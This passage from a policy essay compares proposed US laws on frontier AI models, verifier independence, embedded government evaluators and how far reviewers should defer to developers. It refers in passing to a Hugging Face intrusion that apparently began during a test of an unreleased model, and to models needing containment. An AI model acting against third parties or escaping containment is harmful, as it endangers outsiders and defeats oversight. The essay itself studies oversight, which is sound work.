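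The bill's test for adequate safeguards is more questionable. A model passes if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, after accounting for the size and likelihood of each. A model with a 5% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $5 billion, would pass if its expected benefits were $6 billion. The test has the same flaw as subtracting expected harm from a bid, in that the people who benefit may not be the people who suffer the damage. The developer is also likely to produce the forecast of benefits, and it has good reason to be optimistic.

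Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, defined partly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. An order would have to describe the danger and how the developer could get the restriction lifted. A final order would also need written findings of fact. Anthropic received no such explanation when the government acted against Fable in June.

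Under the bill, a developer should not be able to escape an emergency order by selling its model, because the order would also bind the developer's successors and anyone to whom it assigned its rights. But the verifier requirement leaves a serious gap. It would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, and a new company that bought a frontier model out of bankruptcy would probably fall below both limits. The buyer might not even count as a frontier developer, since the definition covers companies that have trained such a model or started to.

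Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the proposal. Broadband Breakfast reports that the July bill would have barred states from adding new obligations, whereas her November summary would keep state laws more protective than the federal rules. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model could go on sale, so the government would decide instead of the developer. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations for testing. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, a statute would at least give developers and the public something to enforce, which the voluntary arrangement under Executive Order 14409 does not.

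The SAFE AI Act defers least to developers. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release, so the bill would cover the stage at which the Hugging Face intrusion began. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The government could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. The sponsors' outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) includes civil penalties and lets states adopt stronger rules.

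Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months, although the emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once. The July version of the FRONTIER Act might be no faster. The regulator would have 180 days to write rules for verifiers, and the largest developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire one.

A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, but its definitions could defeat its purpose. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

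### Whether reviewers know enough to overrule a developer

The best objection to all these proposals is that the reviewers would often know less than the developers they were overruling. Developers can pay much higher salaries than governments, and they have watched their models throughout training. A weak agency may approve models it can't understand, giving dangerous ones an official endorsement, or it may delay harmless ones because caution is easier to defend. An agency with too few staff to meet its deadlines would also have little time to look for what the developer had missed. In the formula, *r* would be close to *d* while *C* remained high.

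Supporters of independent verification answer that the government doesn't have to employ all the experts. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which backs the FRONTIER Act, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology. He favours a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes." Private verifiers could pay competitive salaries, specialise in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, and develop better tests to win business.

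However, these verifiers would depend on the developers that hire them, like the auditors under September's accord. There are only about five frontier companies, so losing one client could ruin a verifier. The July bill is meant to counter this dependence by requiring verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, and by revoking a verifier's licence if a model it passed turns out to have inadequate safeguards.

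That penalty may come too late to change behaviour. Suppose a lenient verifier adds two percentage points to the chance of a disaster each time it passes a model, and it passes four models a year. On average, it could collect fees for about 12 years before the first disaster exposed it. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. This might encourage firms to enter the market, but it would remove another reason for verifiers to be careful.

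Accountability for outcomes is therefore not enough when the worst outcomes are rare. The regulator should test the verifiers, for instance with the planted flaws described earlier, and publish how many each verifier found. It could also assign verifiers to developers and pay them from a common fund, so that no developer could dismiss a verifier for being strict. The July bill already allows the regulator to order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings.

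Because there are so few frontier companies, government testing may be a realistic alternative to a private testing industry. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that it could be faster and more independent than building such an industry from nothing. The government could still hire private specialists for particular tests.

Evaluators who work inside the companies could reduce the knowledge gap further, because they would see results as they appeared. Amodei has proposed giving them "employee-like access," and thezvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow some form of embedded evaluator. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every company. Evaluators who spend years in one office may come to share its assumptions, so the regulator should rotate them and control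 their pay.

Reviewers do not need to be better AI engineers than the developer's staff. A reviewer who could not have built the model can still notice that nobody tested it without its filters, or that the safety case relies on a monitor that failed last month. The objection that reviewers have less expertise than the developer is strongest for technical choices, so a reviewing body has most reason to defer on those.

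### How much deference on each issue

The reviewing body should normally ask whether the system meets a requirement and leave the engineering method to the developer. A developer that has to block a type of cyberattack is better placed than an official to choose between retraining the model and adding a filter. The exception is engineering that protects people outside the company. After the Hugging Face and Philadelphia incidents, a developer that wants to connect a risky test to the internet should have to show an outside reviewer how it will contain the model.

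Reviewers should defer to the developer on commercial timing almost as much as courts defer to company directors under the business judgment rule. If a model is safe, a reviewing body has no reason to care when it launches, what it costs, or which approved customers the developer serves first. A court supervising an insolvency sale has to look more closely, because creditors depend on the price and the timing. In either case, a seller that uses a deadline to justify shortening the safety review should lose this deference, because the timing then affects safety.

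The developer's view should count for much less when outsiders could be seriously harmed. Its test results are still essential evidence, but the reviewing body should decide for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For moderate harms, a partial review may be enough, in which the body checks the developer's reasoning and repeats the tests that most support it. The body could shorten the review for a developer with a good record, but should not waive it.

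A conflict of interest should shift the burden of proof, as it does under entire fairness. Almost every developer has an interest in releasing its models, so the shift should depend on something more specific, such as an executive's bonus that depends on the launch date or a buyer's promise of jobs for the seller's managers. The developer would then have to prove its case with original test records and testimony from staff who don't stand to gain. The body should be just as strict when a company decides whether its own accident was serious enough to report, because the company has an obvious reason to play it down.

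An irreversible step needs a fresh decision even if the developer is competent and honest, because nobody can limit the loss afterwards. On the invented figures above, deferring to the developer is better if a mistake with hosted access would cost $1 billion, but a full review is better if the same mistake with downloadable weights would cost $20 billion. The developer's chance of being wrong is 3% in both cases. The same reasoning applies to a sale or licence that hands over a copy of the weights.
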